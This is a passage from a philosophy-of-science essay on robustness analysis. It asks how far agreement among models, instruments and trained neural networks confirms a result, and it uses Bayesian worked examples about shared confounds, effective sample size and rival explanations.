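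### How evidence can reach a result indirectly

Orzack and Sober considered only direct evidence for the robust result. Lehtinen (2016), in *Allocating confirmation with derivational robustness*, points out that a model usually has many results and that evidence for one may support another. Lehtinen (2026), in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, sets out how this could work.

Suppose a result follows from a core assumption C together with A₁, A₂ and A₃, and the modeller does not know which of the four it needs. If the result still follows when another assumption replaces A₁, then A₁ was unnecessary, and the modeller should be more confident that the result depends on the remaining assumptions, including C. Their confidence should barely increase if nobody seriously thought A₁ mattered. Unlike repeating an experiment, which can provide new evidence, repeating the same derivation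 adds no support.

So far the modeller has learned only about the models. Observations become relevant when a second result, one that can be checked against measurements, depends on the same core. Climate models, for example, include the warming effect of added carbon dioxide, and they reproduce measured past temperatures as well as projecting future ones. If both results survive the same changes, such as different treatments of clouds, both probably depend on the carbon dioxide, and the measurements then lend some support to the projection. The case is stronger because runs without the added carbon dioxide fail to reproduce the observed warming of about 1 °C. If somebody did reproduce the past temperatures without it, the measurements would no longer support the projection in this way.

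McLoone (2023), in *How to Think About Indirect Confirmation*, argues that inferring support for one result from support for another is unsound in general and works only when certain probabilistic relations hold between the theory and its consequences. His main example is Kepler's use of data about Mars's elliptical orbit to justify a claim about Earth's orbit.

McLoone, Orzack and Sober further objected in 2025 that a valid derivation is a logical truth, and that learning a logical truth should not change anyone's probabilities. Lehtinen replies that this holds only for a reasoner who already knows every consequence of every assumption. Real modellers don't, so they can learn something from a derivation. The reply is convincing, but what they learn this way still comes from derivation rather than observation.

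### Why bathroom scales are different

James Woodward separated several kinds of robustness in *Some Varieties of Robustness* (2006). Three of them matter here.

| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement robustness | The physical procedure that produces the data | The quantity of interest | Avogadro's number from radioactivity and from Brownian motion |
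| Inferential robustness | The assumptions behind the analysis | The data | Several statistical methods applied to one survey |
| Derivational robustness | Some assumptions of a theoretical model | The model's core | The Volterra principle |

Harris uses bathroom scales to explain how measurement differs from modeling. Suppose you step on several scales from different manufacturers and they all show 300 pounds. Your weight caused every reading if you do weigh 300 pounds, whereas otherwise several unrelated faults happened to produce the same wrong number. Volterra's equations and their variants, however, agree about the effect of the poison because of their algebra, and would agree whatever happened to the fish in the Adriatic. The truth of their conclusion therefore cannot by itself explain why they agree.

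Harris also finds an ambiguity in the claim that a result "depends on" the core assumption. It may mean that all models of a certain class with that core yield the result, or that what the core describes causes the result in the actual world. Robustness analysis gives evidence about the models. To draw a conclusion about the world, the modeller also needs an argument that these models represent their subject adequately.

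Lehtinen (2024), in *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, accepts Harris's criticism of the independence condition in the 2010 paper, but argues that independence is required only for a high degree of confidence, not for a modest gain in it. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, has since extended her criticism to Schupbach's explanatory account.

Dethier (2022), in *The Unity of Robustness*, rejects the division between instruments and models. Suppose you want to know whether an object that has fallen for one second is moving at about 10 metres per second. You can point a radar gun at it or calculate the answer from a model of free fall. Either result should raise your confidence, and probability theory has no separate rule for results that come from models. Experiments can also share faults, and a dubious thermometer used in every experiment does the same damage as a false assumption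 made in every model.

Dethier is right that the same rules apply, but those rules do not determine how much weight a given model deserves. The model of free fall deserves its weight because it has a long record of correct predictions, which is the kind of additional support that Harris asks for. If a model lacks such a record, or any other link to observation, we have little basis for applying the rules to it. For learners, we therefore need to know what connects their results to the world.

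### What training adds and what it leaves out

A thermometer's maker calibrates it by exposing it to known temperatures and adjusting the scale until the readings are right. Training similarly uses data to adjust a network's numbers until its outputs improve. A causal chain runs from a dog through the light, the camera and the training procedure to where the network places dogs in its representation. The network therefore has the causal link that Harris finds lacking in models, and it has empirical content that Volterra's equations lack until someone collects data on fish.

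But calibration determines what an instrument measures, and nobody has a list of natural categories to calibrate a network against. As an instrument, network A from the earlier example measures what a labeller would say about a photograph, and network C measures which word is likely to come next. Either network may also be sensitive to natural categories, but the researcher can't assume this, because it is what they are trying to establish.

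Networks contain idealising assumptions too. Network A's filters are designed as if the same features were worth detecting at every position. Network B's objective treats any two crops of a photograph as showing the same thing, which is false if one contains a dog and the other a sofa. Network D's running summary has a fixed size, regardless of how much happens in the recording. Designers accept such assumptions largely because they make training feasible, much as economists assume that cargo melts in transit to keep their models tractable.

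Trained networks differ from models in that their core structure is hard to identify. Volterra wrote negative coupling into his equations and could point to the terms that express it. Training sets the numbers in a network without assigning them meanings. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, draw on earlier work by Boge that describes these numbers as adjustable parameters without content of their own. Researchers can therefore complete the first step of Weisberg's procedure, finding a result that several networks share, but they cannot easily find the structure that produces it.

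Freiesleben and Grote (2023) argue more broadly in *Beyond generalization* that accounts of robustness built for simple analytic models do not fit systems that learn. One reason is this opacity. Another is that predictive success matters more in machine learning than faithful representation, so a network may do very well even if its internal structure does not match the world's. They also observe that researchers usually test a single network on varied data, or merge several networks into one that predicts better, instead of asking what the networks have in common. This is mostly a matter of habit, and studies that compare representations already ask that question.

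Opacity is a harder problem, because Weisberg's conditional needs an "if" clause. One solution is to write the clause in terms of what the researcher controls, as in "*if* a learner has this kind of objective and trains on this kind of data, *then* it will form this grouping." Anybody can test such a statement by training more networks, without knowing how they work inside. The statement is still about learners, though, and how far it supports a claim about the world depends on what the researcher varied.

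### Three architectures and one photo collection

Suppose somebody trains a convolutional network, a transformer and a recurrent network on the same million photographs with the same objective, and all three separate animals from vehicles. The networks are three analyses of one body of data rather than three observations, so their agreement is a case of inferential robustness. Similarly, if three statisticians apply different methods to one survey and agree, the result probably does not come from the quirks of one method. But if the survey reached only homeowners, all three will get the same skewed answer.

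The agreement does support the conditional claim that a network trained on photographs like these, with this objective, will separate animals from vehicles whichever of the three architectures it has. By Lehtinen's reasoning, how much support the agreement adds depends on how much doubt there was beforehand. A recurrent network that reads an image strip by strip might well have picked up different regularities than a convolutional one, so its agreement is informative. Agreement from a second transformer with a few more layers would add much less.

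The comparison also makes the photographs somewhat better evidence than they were with a single network. One network's clusters might have been a by-product of its architecture and revealed little about what was in the pictures. After the comparison, the clusters are more likely to depend on something in the photographs. But that something could still be the grass under the animals and the tarmac under the vehicles, because agreement between networks doesn't show how well the photographs represent the world.

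Indirect confirmation might extend the argument a little. Suppose the three networks also divide the dogs into two groups that no biologist has noticed. Biologists have ample independent evidence for the difference between animals and vehicles, and if the networks used the same features for both groupings, such as the proportions of the body, some of that evidence might carry over to the new one. If the new division depends on which brand of camera took the picture, that evidence is irrelevant to it. The similarity score would be the same in both cases, so the researcher has to find out what the groupings depend on, for instance by altering the photographs and retraining.

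### Three sensors and one set of objects

Suppose a researcher records several thousand animals and vehicles with a camera, a microphone and a depth scanner, which measures distance by timing a reflected pulse of light. Three networks with the same architecture and objective each train on a different type of recording, without labels, and all three sort the objects into the same two groups.

This is much closer to the case of the scales. A single dog affected three devices through different physical processes. A smear on the camera lens cannot distort the sound, and wind noise cannot change the depth readings. If the objects really fell into two groups, that would explain the agreement. Otherwise, unrelated faults would have had to produce the same division three times.

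The shared architecture and objective matter less here than one might expect. An objective that tends to split any data into two clusters could explain why each network has two, but not easily why the *same* dog ends up with the same horses in all three, since the information about which sound belongs with which picture comes from the recordings rather than the objective.

A written description would be less useful as a third sensor than the depth scanner, because a dog can affect a text only through the writer, who has usually already classified the animal. A network trained on text is therefore more like a reader of witness statements than another measuring instrument.

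Even with three physical sensors, the researcher should examine each network separately before comparing them. Schuster and Boge make this point about methods for explaining a network's outputs. Several methods can agree and all be wrong, so each should first give consistent explanations in closely related cases. Here, the researcher could similarly record the same dog on another day and check that each network still places it among the animals.

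The choice of objects can also mislead. If a host invites only jockeys and wrestlers, three accurate scales will all show a light group and a heavy group. The difference in weight is real, but the gap is there because the host invited nobody of middling weight. Similarly, if the researcher recorded only large mammals and motor vehicles, the sensors would correctly register two groups, but that would not show that the gap persists once tortoises, bicycles and horse-drawn carts are included. The setting could also mislead if all the animals were in a field and all the vehicles in a garage. The light, the echoes and the depth readings would each reveal the location, so the same design flaw would affect all three networks through different physical signals.

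The researcher could combine the two designs by training all three architectures on each type of recording. The resulting nine networks could show whether the grouping survives changes of both architecture and sensor. The researcher would still have only three recordings of each object.

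## How much agreement is worth when errors are shared

Agreement among nine networks that learned from three recordings of each object is stronger evidence than the result of one network, but weaker than agreement among nine independent observers. We can use simple probability to calculate how large the difference can be, given estimates of how often the learners go wrong and how often they go wrong together.

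### Wimsatt's argument

Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, borrowed from the statistical theory that engineers use to predict breakdowns. A long derivation is like a machine in which every part has to work. If each of its m steps has a probability p of containing an error, the derivation is sound with probability (1 − p)^m. With twenty steps and a 1 per cent risk of error in each, the risk of at least one error is about 18 per cent.

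When several separate derivations reach the same conclusion, it loses its support only if all of them fail. If n derivations fail independently, each with probability p, all of them fail with probability p^n. Three such derivations with an 18 per cent risk each would all fail about 0.6 per cent of the time. Wimsatt concludes that a result with independent support is always more certain than the strongest single argument for it. He opens with a remark by the philosopher Charles Peirce, who wanted reasoning to be like a cable, whose fibres may be slender as long as there are enough of them.

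Suppose that five learners all divide dogs into the same two groups, and that no biologist has noticed this division. Suppose also that if the division is not real, each learner still has a probability of 0.2 of producing it. If these errors are independent, all five learners will make them with probability 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or about once in 3,000 cases. (The 0.2 must be the probability of this particular mistake. Learners that go wrong in different ways will not agree.)

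To work out how probable the category is after the agreement, we need two more numbers. Say that the researcher gave it a probability of 0.3 beforehand, and that all five learners would agree with probability 0.9 if it were real. Bayes' theorem then gives:

P(real | agreement) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.00032) ≈ 0.999

Now suppose that all five learned from the same photographs. There is a probability of 0.1 that something in the photographs, such as a difference between two brands of camera, would produce the division in every learner even if dogs did not divide that way. Otherwise the learners err independently, as before. The probability of false agreement becomes:

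0.1 + 0.9 × 0.00032 ≈ 0.1003

This is more than 300 times the earlier figure, and nearly all of it comes from the confound. The probability that the category is real falls to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.7 × 0.1003), or about 0.79.

The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of learners. For simplicity, the probability of agreement about a real category stays at 0.9.

| Learners that agree | False agreement without the confound | Probability that the category is real | False agreement with the confound | Probability that the category is real |
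|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.136 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.98 | 0.107 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.00032 | 0.999 | 0.1003 | 0.79 |
| 20 | about 10⁻¹⁴ | almost 1 | 0.1000 | 0.79 |

With the confound, going from five learners to twenty raises the probability of the category by less than a thousandth. Agreement can multiply the odds in favour of the category by at most 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, however many learners agree. The researcher would gain far more by reducing the probability of the confound. If it were 0.01 instead of 0.1, two agreeing learners would raise the probability of the category to 0.89, which is higher than any number of learners can raise it with the original photographs.

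Agreement also makes the rival explanation more probable. Before the comparison, the probability that the category was not real but the photographs would mimic it was 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. After all five learners agree, it is about 0.21. The confound predicts the agreement as well as the real category does, so both become more probable and coincidence becomes less probable.

In practice nobody knows that the probability of a confound is 0.1. That figure is a judgement about the photographs, and it cannot be inferred from the learners' agreement. Someone who reports only the number of learners and their individual error rates is in effect assuming that the probability is zero.

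### The effective number of learners

Statisticians often express the cost of shared errors as a smaller number of independent sources. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller set of independent ones, and that the value of each additional source can fall very quickly. The usual formula for n learners is:

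effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here r is the average correlation between the errors of two learners. It is 0 if one learner's errors don't help predict the other's, and 1 if the two always err on the same inputs. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, credits the formula to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Similarly, a pollster learns less from interviewing four members of one household than from interviewing four strangers, because members of a household tend to give similar answers.

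The formula comes from averaging. Suppose each learner estimates some quantity with an error whose variance (its average squared size) is v. The average of n estimates has an error variance of v/n if the errors are independent, and v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n if every pair of errors has correlation r. The effective number is the number of independent learners whose average would be as precise as that of the n correlated learners.

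Twenty learners with r = 0.6 therefore count as 20 / 12.4, or about 1.6, independent learners. A thousand would count as about 1.67, and adding more would barely raise that, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which is also about 1.67.

The formula assumes that all pairs of learners have roughly the same correlation. Suppose nine of ten learners are exact copies and the tenth is independent. Of the 45 pairs, 36 have a correlation of 1 and nine have a correlation of 0, so the average is 0.8 and the effective number is about 1.2. That figure is right for the average of all ten outputs, because the nine copies dominate it. But if all ten learners agree, their agreement is worth as much as that of two independent learners. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a related problem in panels of AI models that vote on which of two answers is better.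 When errors are concentrated in a subgroup of the panel, the average correlation can fall while majority decisions become less reliable.

Replacing n with the effective number in Wimsatt's formula also gives the wrong answer. In the example with the confound, each learner wrongly produces the division with probability 0.28, and any two both do so with probability 0.136. The correlation between their errors is therefore (0.136 − 0.28²) / (0.28 × 0.72), or about 0.29, so the five learners count as 2.3. But 0.28 to the power 2.3 is about 0.05, which is about half the true probability of false agreement. With very many learners, the effective number approaches 3.5, and the same method gives 0.01 when the true probability is 0.1. Hossain and colleagues report that ten AI judges (five models, each prompted in two ways) count as about 3.5, but they similarly warn that this figure does not predict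 how often a majority will be right or mean that 3.5 judges could replace the ten.

Errors can also be partly shared. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) represents each model's tendency to err as the sum of a hidden factor common to all models and noise specific to that model. As a simple case, suppose that a learner errs whenever a common pull towards error is stronger than its own resistance, and that the pull and all the resistances are drawn independently from the same bell curve. Each learner then errs half the time. All n learners err only if the pull is the largest of the n + 1 numbers, and since each number is equally likely to be the largest, the probability is 1/(n + 1). For five learners this is 1 in 6, compared with 1 in 32 if their errors were independent. For twenty it is 1 in 21, compared with about 1 in a million. In this case the probability of false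 agreement approaches zero as learners are added, but so slowly that adding them is a poor way to reduce it.

Kohli reports that when nine AI models agreed unanimously on how one sentence related to another, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time. If their errors had been independent, the expected figure would have been 99.99 per cent.

Kohli could calculate this because 100 people had labelled each item. A researcher who wants to know whether a new division of dogs is natural has no such labels. They can measure how correlated the learners' errors are on categories biologists have already established, but must assume that the correlation is the same for the new division. This assumption is weakest when the new division is unlike the established categories.

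### Three meanings of independence

Philosophers writing about robustness have used "independent" in at least three ways, which Schupbach sets out in terms of probability. Let R₁ be the finding that the first learner produces the grouping, R₂ the finding that the second learner does, and H the hypothesis that the category is real.

| Independence | Condition | What it means for learners |
|---|---|---|
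| Unconditional | P(R₁ and R₂) = P(R₁) × P(R₂) | One learner's result does not change the probability of the other's |
| Reliability | Whether one method misleads us has no bearing on whether the other does | One learner's error does not change the probability that the other errs |
| Confirmational | R₁ supports H to the same degree whether or not we already know R₂ | A second agreement counts for as much as the first |

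If learners' results were unconditionally independent, their agreement would be worthless as evidence. Two accurate thermometers in the same room will show nearly the same temperature, so either reading is an excellent guide to the other. In the five-learner example without the confound, a learner produces the grouping with probability 0.41, but this rises to 0.73 once another learner has produced it, because they may both be detecting the same category. Schupbach recounts that Orzack and Sober rejected unconditional independence for a similar reason. Levins's procedure requires models to share a biological assumption, so their results are bound to be related.

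Wimsatt's p^n requires reliability independence, a condition he later stated explicitly in terms of how methods fail. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann have studied it in the most mathematical detail. Learners that share a dataset violate this condition. Suppose the division of dogs is not real. Allowing for the confound, the first learner errs with probability 0.28. If it errs, the second errs with probability 0.49, because the first error makes a problem with the photographs more likely. If the first four learners err, the fifth errs with probability 0.99.

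These learners are not confirmationally independent either, since the fifth agreement adds almost nothing to the case for the category. Branden Fitelson defined this condition in *A Bayesian Account of Independent Evidence with Applications*, and Elisabeth Lloyd proposed it as the kind of diversity that matters when climate models agree. Schupbach explains that two results are confirmationally independent if the hypothesis "screens off" one from the other, so that once we know whether the hypothesis is true, learning one result gives us no further information about the other. The learners' errors would meet this condition if there were no confound. But with the confound, we can know that the category is not real and still not know whether the photographs are misleading, and each learner's result is a clue to whether they are.

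A difference in materials doesn't guarantee any of these conditions, though it is easily mistaken for them. Ian Hacking argued that we can trust what several kinds of microscope show because they rely on unrelated pieces of physics. Stegenga and Menon call this kind of difference ontic independence and report that many philosophers have taken it to be what robustness requires. A researcher can check for it by looking at how the learners work, and it makes shared errors less likely but doesn't rule them out. For example, a camera and a microphone have little physics in common, yet both can reveal that every animal was in a field.

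Schupbach objects that perfectly good robustness analyses fail all three conditions. Brown used the same water, lens and lighting in his experiments with different kinds of pollen, so any of these could have misled him every time. After several pollens, the next one also added less support than the first. Schupbach argues that calling the experiments "partly" independent does not help much, because some were not even close to independent and it is unclear that making them more independent would have improved the argument. He therefore replaces independence with the ability to eliminate rival explanations.

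Schupbach has shown that scientists do not look for independence when they choose a new experiment, but independence still matters for what they may conclude afterwards. Many explanations remained possible after Brown's early experiments, and he would have been badly wrong to multiply the experiments' individual error rates together.

### When more varied evidence confirms less

Bovens and Hartmann (2002) showed in *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments* that the variety-of-evidence thesis is false as a general rule. According to this thesis, which many philosophers of science accept, more varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal. Most robustness arguments seem to rely on something like it.

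In their model, a reliable instrument always reports the truth. An unreliable one ignores the world and says yes at random, with probability a. The researcher does not know which type they have, but thinks that it is reliable with probability r. They have received one positive report and can obtain another from the same instrument or from a new, independent one. If the second report is also positive, Bovens and Hartmann find that the same instrument provides *stronger* support whenever:

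(1 − a)(1 − r) > 1/2

If a = 0.2, r = 0.2, the hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.3, and the instruments test it directly, one positive report raises its probability to 0.49. A second positive report raises it to 0.68 if it comes from a new instrument and to 0.76 if it comes from the same one.

This happens because a second report from the same instrument also tests that instrument. An unreliable instrument seldom gives even one positive report, and would give two in a row only 4 per cent of the time. Two positive reports from one instrument therefore raise the probability that it is reliable from 0.2 to 0.65. If the reports come from two instruments, the probability that each is reliable rises only to 0.38. The condition holds when the researcher initially has little trust in the instruments and an unreliable instrument would rarely give a positive report.

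Claveau (2013) objects in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* that unreliable scientific instruments are seldom random in this way. In 2011 the OPERA collaboration measured neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. Repeating the measurement with the same equipment would have convinced nobody, because physicists suspected a systematic bias that would produce the same result. A second experiment, ICARUS, used the same neutrino beam from CERN but a different detector, so it was partly independent. The anomaly turned out to come from OPERA's equipment.

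Claveau therefore changed the model so that an unreliable source has a fixed bias towards yes or no. A second report from the same source then adds nothing, and fully independent reports now always give more support than fully dependent ones. With the numbers above, the probability stays at 0.49 after a second report from the same source but rises to 0.68 after a report from an independent source.

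Both models have counterparts among learners. A network might find its two groups of dogs only through a fluke of its random starting values, in which case it behaves somewhat like a random instrument. Training the same network again from new starting values is a sensible test for this, and it may be more useful than training a quite different network whose own reliability is just as doubtful. Claveau's version fits better if the worry is that the groups reflect a difference between the cameras used for the photographs. Every copy of the network will find that difference, so retraining is useless as a test.

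Claveau also considered partly independent sources and again found that more independence can weaken the support for a hypothesis, but only if the researcher thinks each source is less than about 18 per cent likely to be reliable. For example, suppose each source is reliable with probability 0.01 and an unreliable source has a bias towards yes with probability 0.1. From a prior of 0.3, two positive reports raise the probability of the hypothesis to 0.32 if the sources share everything, to 0.46 if they are four-fifths of the way to full independence on Claveau's scale, and to only 0.34 if they are fully independent. The partly independent sources give more support because two positive reports must be true if even one source is reliable, and the chance that one is reliable while the other merely has a bias towards yes is about seven times as high as under full independence. The exception therefore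 depends on how the scale defines the cases between the two extremes, and on sources so unlikely to be reliable that hardly anybody would use them.

Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, found exceptions that are harder to dismiss, because they occur even when the sources are probably reliable. They added a second kind of variety, in which reports concern different testable consequences of a hypothesis. In one of their examples, the hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.5 and the source is reliable with probability 0.75. Each consequence holds with probability 0.33 if the hypothesis is true and 0.01 if it is false. One positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis to 0.79. If the same source then reports that a *different* consequence holds, the probability falls to 0.67. Both consequences are unlikely to hold together even if the hypothesis is true, so a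 source biased towards yes now explains the reports better.

This case could easily arise in research with learners. Suppose that one network, using one set of photographs, confirms that the two groups of dogs differ in body shape, gait, coat and posture. Even a genuine division would seldom show up in all four, so the run of positive results may be a reason to suspect the photographs. Sources that do not share a bias avoid much of this problem, but Claveau and Grenier find exceptions there too, and conclude that the variety-of-evidence thesis is at best a rule of thumb.

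All these models simplify heavily. Osimani and Landes (2023), in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, point out that an unreliable source in the earlier models provides no relevant information, because it is either completely random or completely biased. Trained networks usually fall somewhere between that and full reliability. A network that relies partly on grass and partly on legs will still be right about many animals. The exact thresholds, such as 18 per cent, should therefore not be applied to real learners, but the mechanism should still apply, because any second result can change our opinion of the source as well as of the hypothesis.

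Another criticism is that the variety-of-evidence thesis may not apply to robustness analysis at all. Justus (2012), in *The Elusive Basis of Inferential Robustness*, examined complex models of ecosystems and the global climate, and rejected the claim that agreement among such models is a form of varied evidence and therefore confirms a result. The thesis compares bodies of evidence, and models that agree need not add any evidence. It therefore offers little support for counting three architectures trained on one photo collection as three pieces of evidence, but it does apply to three sensors pointed at the same dogs, with the exceptions above.

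### Small gains and high confidence

Agreement is worth something even when no one has proved the learners independent. In the table, agreement from a second learner raises the probability of the category from 0.58 to 0.74, even though the photographs may mislead both, because it makes it much less likely that the first learner's result was an error peculiar to that learner.

Lehtinen makes the same point about theoretical models. Showing that a result does not depend on one suspect assumption is enough to raise confidence in it. But if the result depends on a false assumption that all the models share, it may be false no matter how often the modeller changes the others. When a convolutional network and a transformer learn from the same photographs, the photographs could have the same effect as that shared assumption.

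High confidence in a result requires what Lehtinen calls absolute independence, which means that every assumption in the models is either true or shown to make no difference to the result. He argues that it is absurd for critics to demand this before granting any benefit, since robustness analysis would then be useless until the modeller had checked the last assumption. He also allows a weaker version, in which background knowledge makes it very improbable that the unchecked assumptions are responsible for the result.

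The five-learner example shows that even the weaker version is strict. For the category to reach a probability of 0.95, the probability of a confound in the photographs must be below about 0.02, and for 0.99 it must be below about 0.004. Training more learners on those photographs cannot lower the probability of a confound, so the researcher has to examine the photographs or collect data that would not share their faults.

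## Choosing variations that can rule out a rival

Suppose the researcher can add only one more learner after the first five have all divided dogs into the same two groups. At this point the probability that the division is real is 0.79. Nearly all of the remaining 0.21 goes to the rival explanation that the photographs are misleading, for instance because they come from two brands of camera.

The researcher could train the sixth learner on the same photographs. That learner would be sure to agree with the others whether the division comes from the dogs or the cameras, so its agreement would leave the probability at about 0.79. Alternatively, the researcher could record the dogs with a depth scanner and train the sixth learner on the scans, which contain no trace of the cameras. Suppose this learner will agree with probability 0.95 if the division is real. If the cameras produced the division,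 it can agree only through an error of its own, which has probability 0.2, as before.

In the table, the weight of an explanation is its prior probability multiplied by the probability it gives to all the findings so far.

| Explanation | Weight after five agreements | Probability that the scan learner agrees | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The division is real | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.2565 | 0.0135 |
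| The photographs mislead every learner | 0.07 | 0.2 | 0.014 | 0.056 |
| Five separate errors coincided | 0.0002 | 0.2 | 0.00004 | 0.00016 |

The probability that the division is real rises to 0.2565 / 0.2705, or about 0.95, if the scan learner agrees, and falls to about 0.19 if it disagrees.

### Schupbach's rule

Schupbach turns this kind of reasoning into a general rule. A new means of detection counts if the target hypothesis strongly predicts that it will yield the result and a rival not yet ruled out strongly predicts that it will not. A set of means is diverse, in his sense, to the extent that they can be ordered so that each one distinguishes the target from some rival that the earlier ones did not rule out.

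This definition explains why he rejects independence as the measure of diversity. Independence is a relation among the methods and their results, and a researcher can increase it without testing the explanation in doubt. A learner with a new architecture and a new objective does not test the camera explanation if it trains on the old photographs. An exact copy of the first learner, retrained on photographs from a single brand of camera, would test it directly, although the two learners would share nearly everything else.

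A variation can also support the rival explanation. Early electron micrographs of bacteria showed bag-shaped membranes, which biologists named mesosomes. Biologists later found that mesosomes did not reliably appear when samples were prepared in other ways, and concluded that the original preparation had created them.

Schupbach gives five conditions for a successful step in a robustness analysis. For the dogs they are as follows.

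1. Past detections: several means have already yielded the result. Five learners have produced the division.
2. Success: the target and the rival both explain those detections. A real division would account for the agreement, and so would the cameras.
3. Competition: the evidence gives a reason to accept at most one of the two explanations. They need not contradict each other, but whoever accepts one no longer needs the other to explain the agreement.
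4. Discrimination: there is a further means for which the target strongly predicts the result and the rival strongly predicts its absence. The depth scans roughly meet this condition.
5. New detection: the further means does yield the result.

### Why the target gains what the rival had

Call the target H, the rival H′ and every other possibility C. Let E stand for the past detections. If H and H′ cannot both be true, Bayes' theorem gives:

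P(H | E) = P(H)P(E | H) / [P(H)P(E | H) + P(H′)P(E | H′) + P(C)P(E | C)]

The three terms in the denominator are the three weights in the table. A new detection multiplies each term by the probability of that detection under its hypothesis. By the discrimination condition, this probability is close to 1 for H and close to 0 for H′, while for C it can be anything up to 1. The numerator hardly changes, but the denominator loses nearly all of the rival's term and perhaps part of C's, so the fraction must rise. With a perfectly discriminating learner, the denominator in the example would fall from 0.3402 to about 0.27, and the probability of a real division would rise from 0.79 to more than 0.999.

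Ruling out a rival removes its term, P(H′)P(E | H′), which is its prior plausibility multiplied by how well it explained the earlier results. The target therefore gains most when the rival is strong, which Schupbach calls "spoils to the victor". It gains almost no support when the rival is an explanation that nobody took seriously or one that fitted the earlier results badly.

But agreement on the new test also raises the probability of any rival that the test can't rule out. Suppose people may also pose the two kinds of dog differently, in a way that shows up in the scans as well as the photographs, and that this second confound also has probability 0.1 if the division is not real. After the five agreements, the probability that the division is real is then only 0.66. Agreement from the scan learner raises this to 0.75, but it also raises the probability of the posing explanation from 0.17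 to 0.21.

The derivation needs a change when both explanations could be true at once. The dogs may really divide into two groups *and* the cameras may differ in a way that would have been enough to produce the division. Evidence against the cameras then removes one of the ways in which the division could be real, so it is less obvious that the target gains. Schupbach's answer is to write the probability of the target as a weighted average:

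P(H | E) = P(H | E and H′) × P(H′ | E) + P(H | E and not H′) × P(not H′ | E)

Suppose that the prior probability of a real division is 0.3, that the prior probability of the cameras alone being enough to produce the agreement is 0.1, and that the two are independent. If the cameras were enough, the five learners would have agreed in any case, so their agreement is no evidence about the dogs and the probability of a real division stays at 0.3. If the cameras were not enough, the agreement raises it to 0.999. After the agreement, these two cases have probabilities of 0.29 and 0.71, so the weighted average probability of a real division is about 0.80. Once the researcher rules out the cameras, that probability rises to 0.999, because the earlier agreement now counts fully as evidence for the division.

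### How sharp the test has to be

Schupbach measures how strongly a hypothesis h explains a finding e with a formula that he developed with Jan Sprenger:

explanatory power = [P(h | e) − P(h | not e)] / [P(h | e) + P(h | not e)]

Explanatory power runs from −1 to 1, and the discrimination condition requires values close to 1. The scan learner falls short, since the real division explains its agreement with a power of 0.66 and the camera explanation would explain its disagreement with a power of 0.88. The learner is still clearly worth training, so the condition is better read as an ideal than as a minimum.

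Lehtinen raises a more serious objection to the same condition. He argues that if the target makes the next detection almost certain, the modeller must already believe that the changed assumption makes no difference, so the test can teach them very little. This does not quite follow for learners. The researcher can be nearly certain that the scan learner would agree *if* the division were real, but still be unsure whether it will agree because the division may not be real. Before the test, the overall probability of agreement is about 0.80, and it would be lower if the rival were more plausible. But Lehtinen is right that researchers often cannot be nearly certain how a learner would respond to a real division, since a new sensor may be unable to register it.

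Suppose the two groups differ mostly in coat colour, so that a depth scanner would detect a real division with a probability of only 0.6. Agreement would still raise the probability of a real division to 0.92, nearly as high as before, but disagreement would lower it only to 0.66, instead of 0.19. Agreement from a learner that is poor at detecting a category can therefore support it almost as well as agreement from a good one, but the poor learner's failure to find the category is much weaker evidence against it.

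### Harris's objections

Schupbach holds that his rule covers theoretical models as well as experiments. Winsberg, in *Rebooting Robustness in Climate Science*, takes the same view and uses the rule to explain why agreement among climate models has value. Harris accepts the rule for experiments like those on Brownian motion but objects to extending it to models.

Schupbach's target hypothesis has to explain the agreement, but as Harris argued about Volterra's equations, a fact about the world cannot by itself explain why models agree. If an intervention wipes out the disease in several models of an epidemic, the target hypothesis must therefore be both that the intervention would work and that the models are adequate, not by luck, for finding out whether it would. Harris's example of luck is a model in which the liver breaks down a drug that the kidneys actually clear. The model might predict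 the right concentration in the blood, but only by coincidence.

Harris notes that explaining the reading on bathroom scales takes a similar conjunction, because a person's weight explains the reading only if the scales work. The target hypothesis adopted earlier for learners already has this form. It is that the learners form the grouping *because of* some structure in the world, so a researcher defending it has to argue both that the structure exists and that it explains why the learners form the grouping.

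Harris then presents a dilemma for models that make incompatible assumptions. Winsberg imagines a simulation in which the climate's sensitivity (the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide) comes out above 2 °C. The result might be an artefact of how the simulation represents clouds, which are too small for a grid with cells 50 to 100 kilometres wide. A second simulation with a different cloud scheme produces the same result. Harris argues that someone who believes the choice of scheme matters must hold that, except by luck, at most one simulation can be adequate. The target hypothesis, that both are adequate, is then impossible. Someone who believes the choice doesn't matter expects the same result from both, so no rival predicts a different one. Someone who is undecided knows that Schupbach's conditions fail either way.

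Yet agreement can still be informative in such cases. Harris imagines a detective who knows that exactly one person in a room saw a murder. If everyone there names the same suspect, and they have not colluded, the detective should become more confident, because the real witness, whoever it is, has named that suspect. The detective can't explain the agreement by supposing that they all saw the crime. Harris concludes that the fact of agreement matters here, not the reason for it. She adds that applying this argument to models requires knowing something about how well the chosen models cover the plausible ones.

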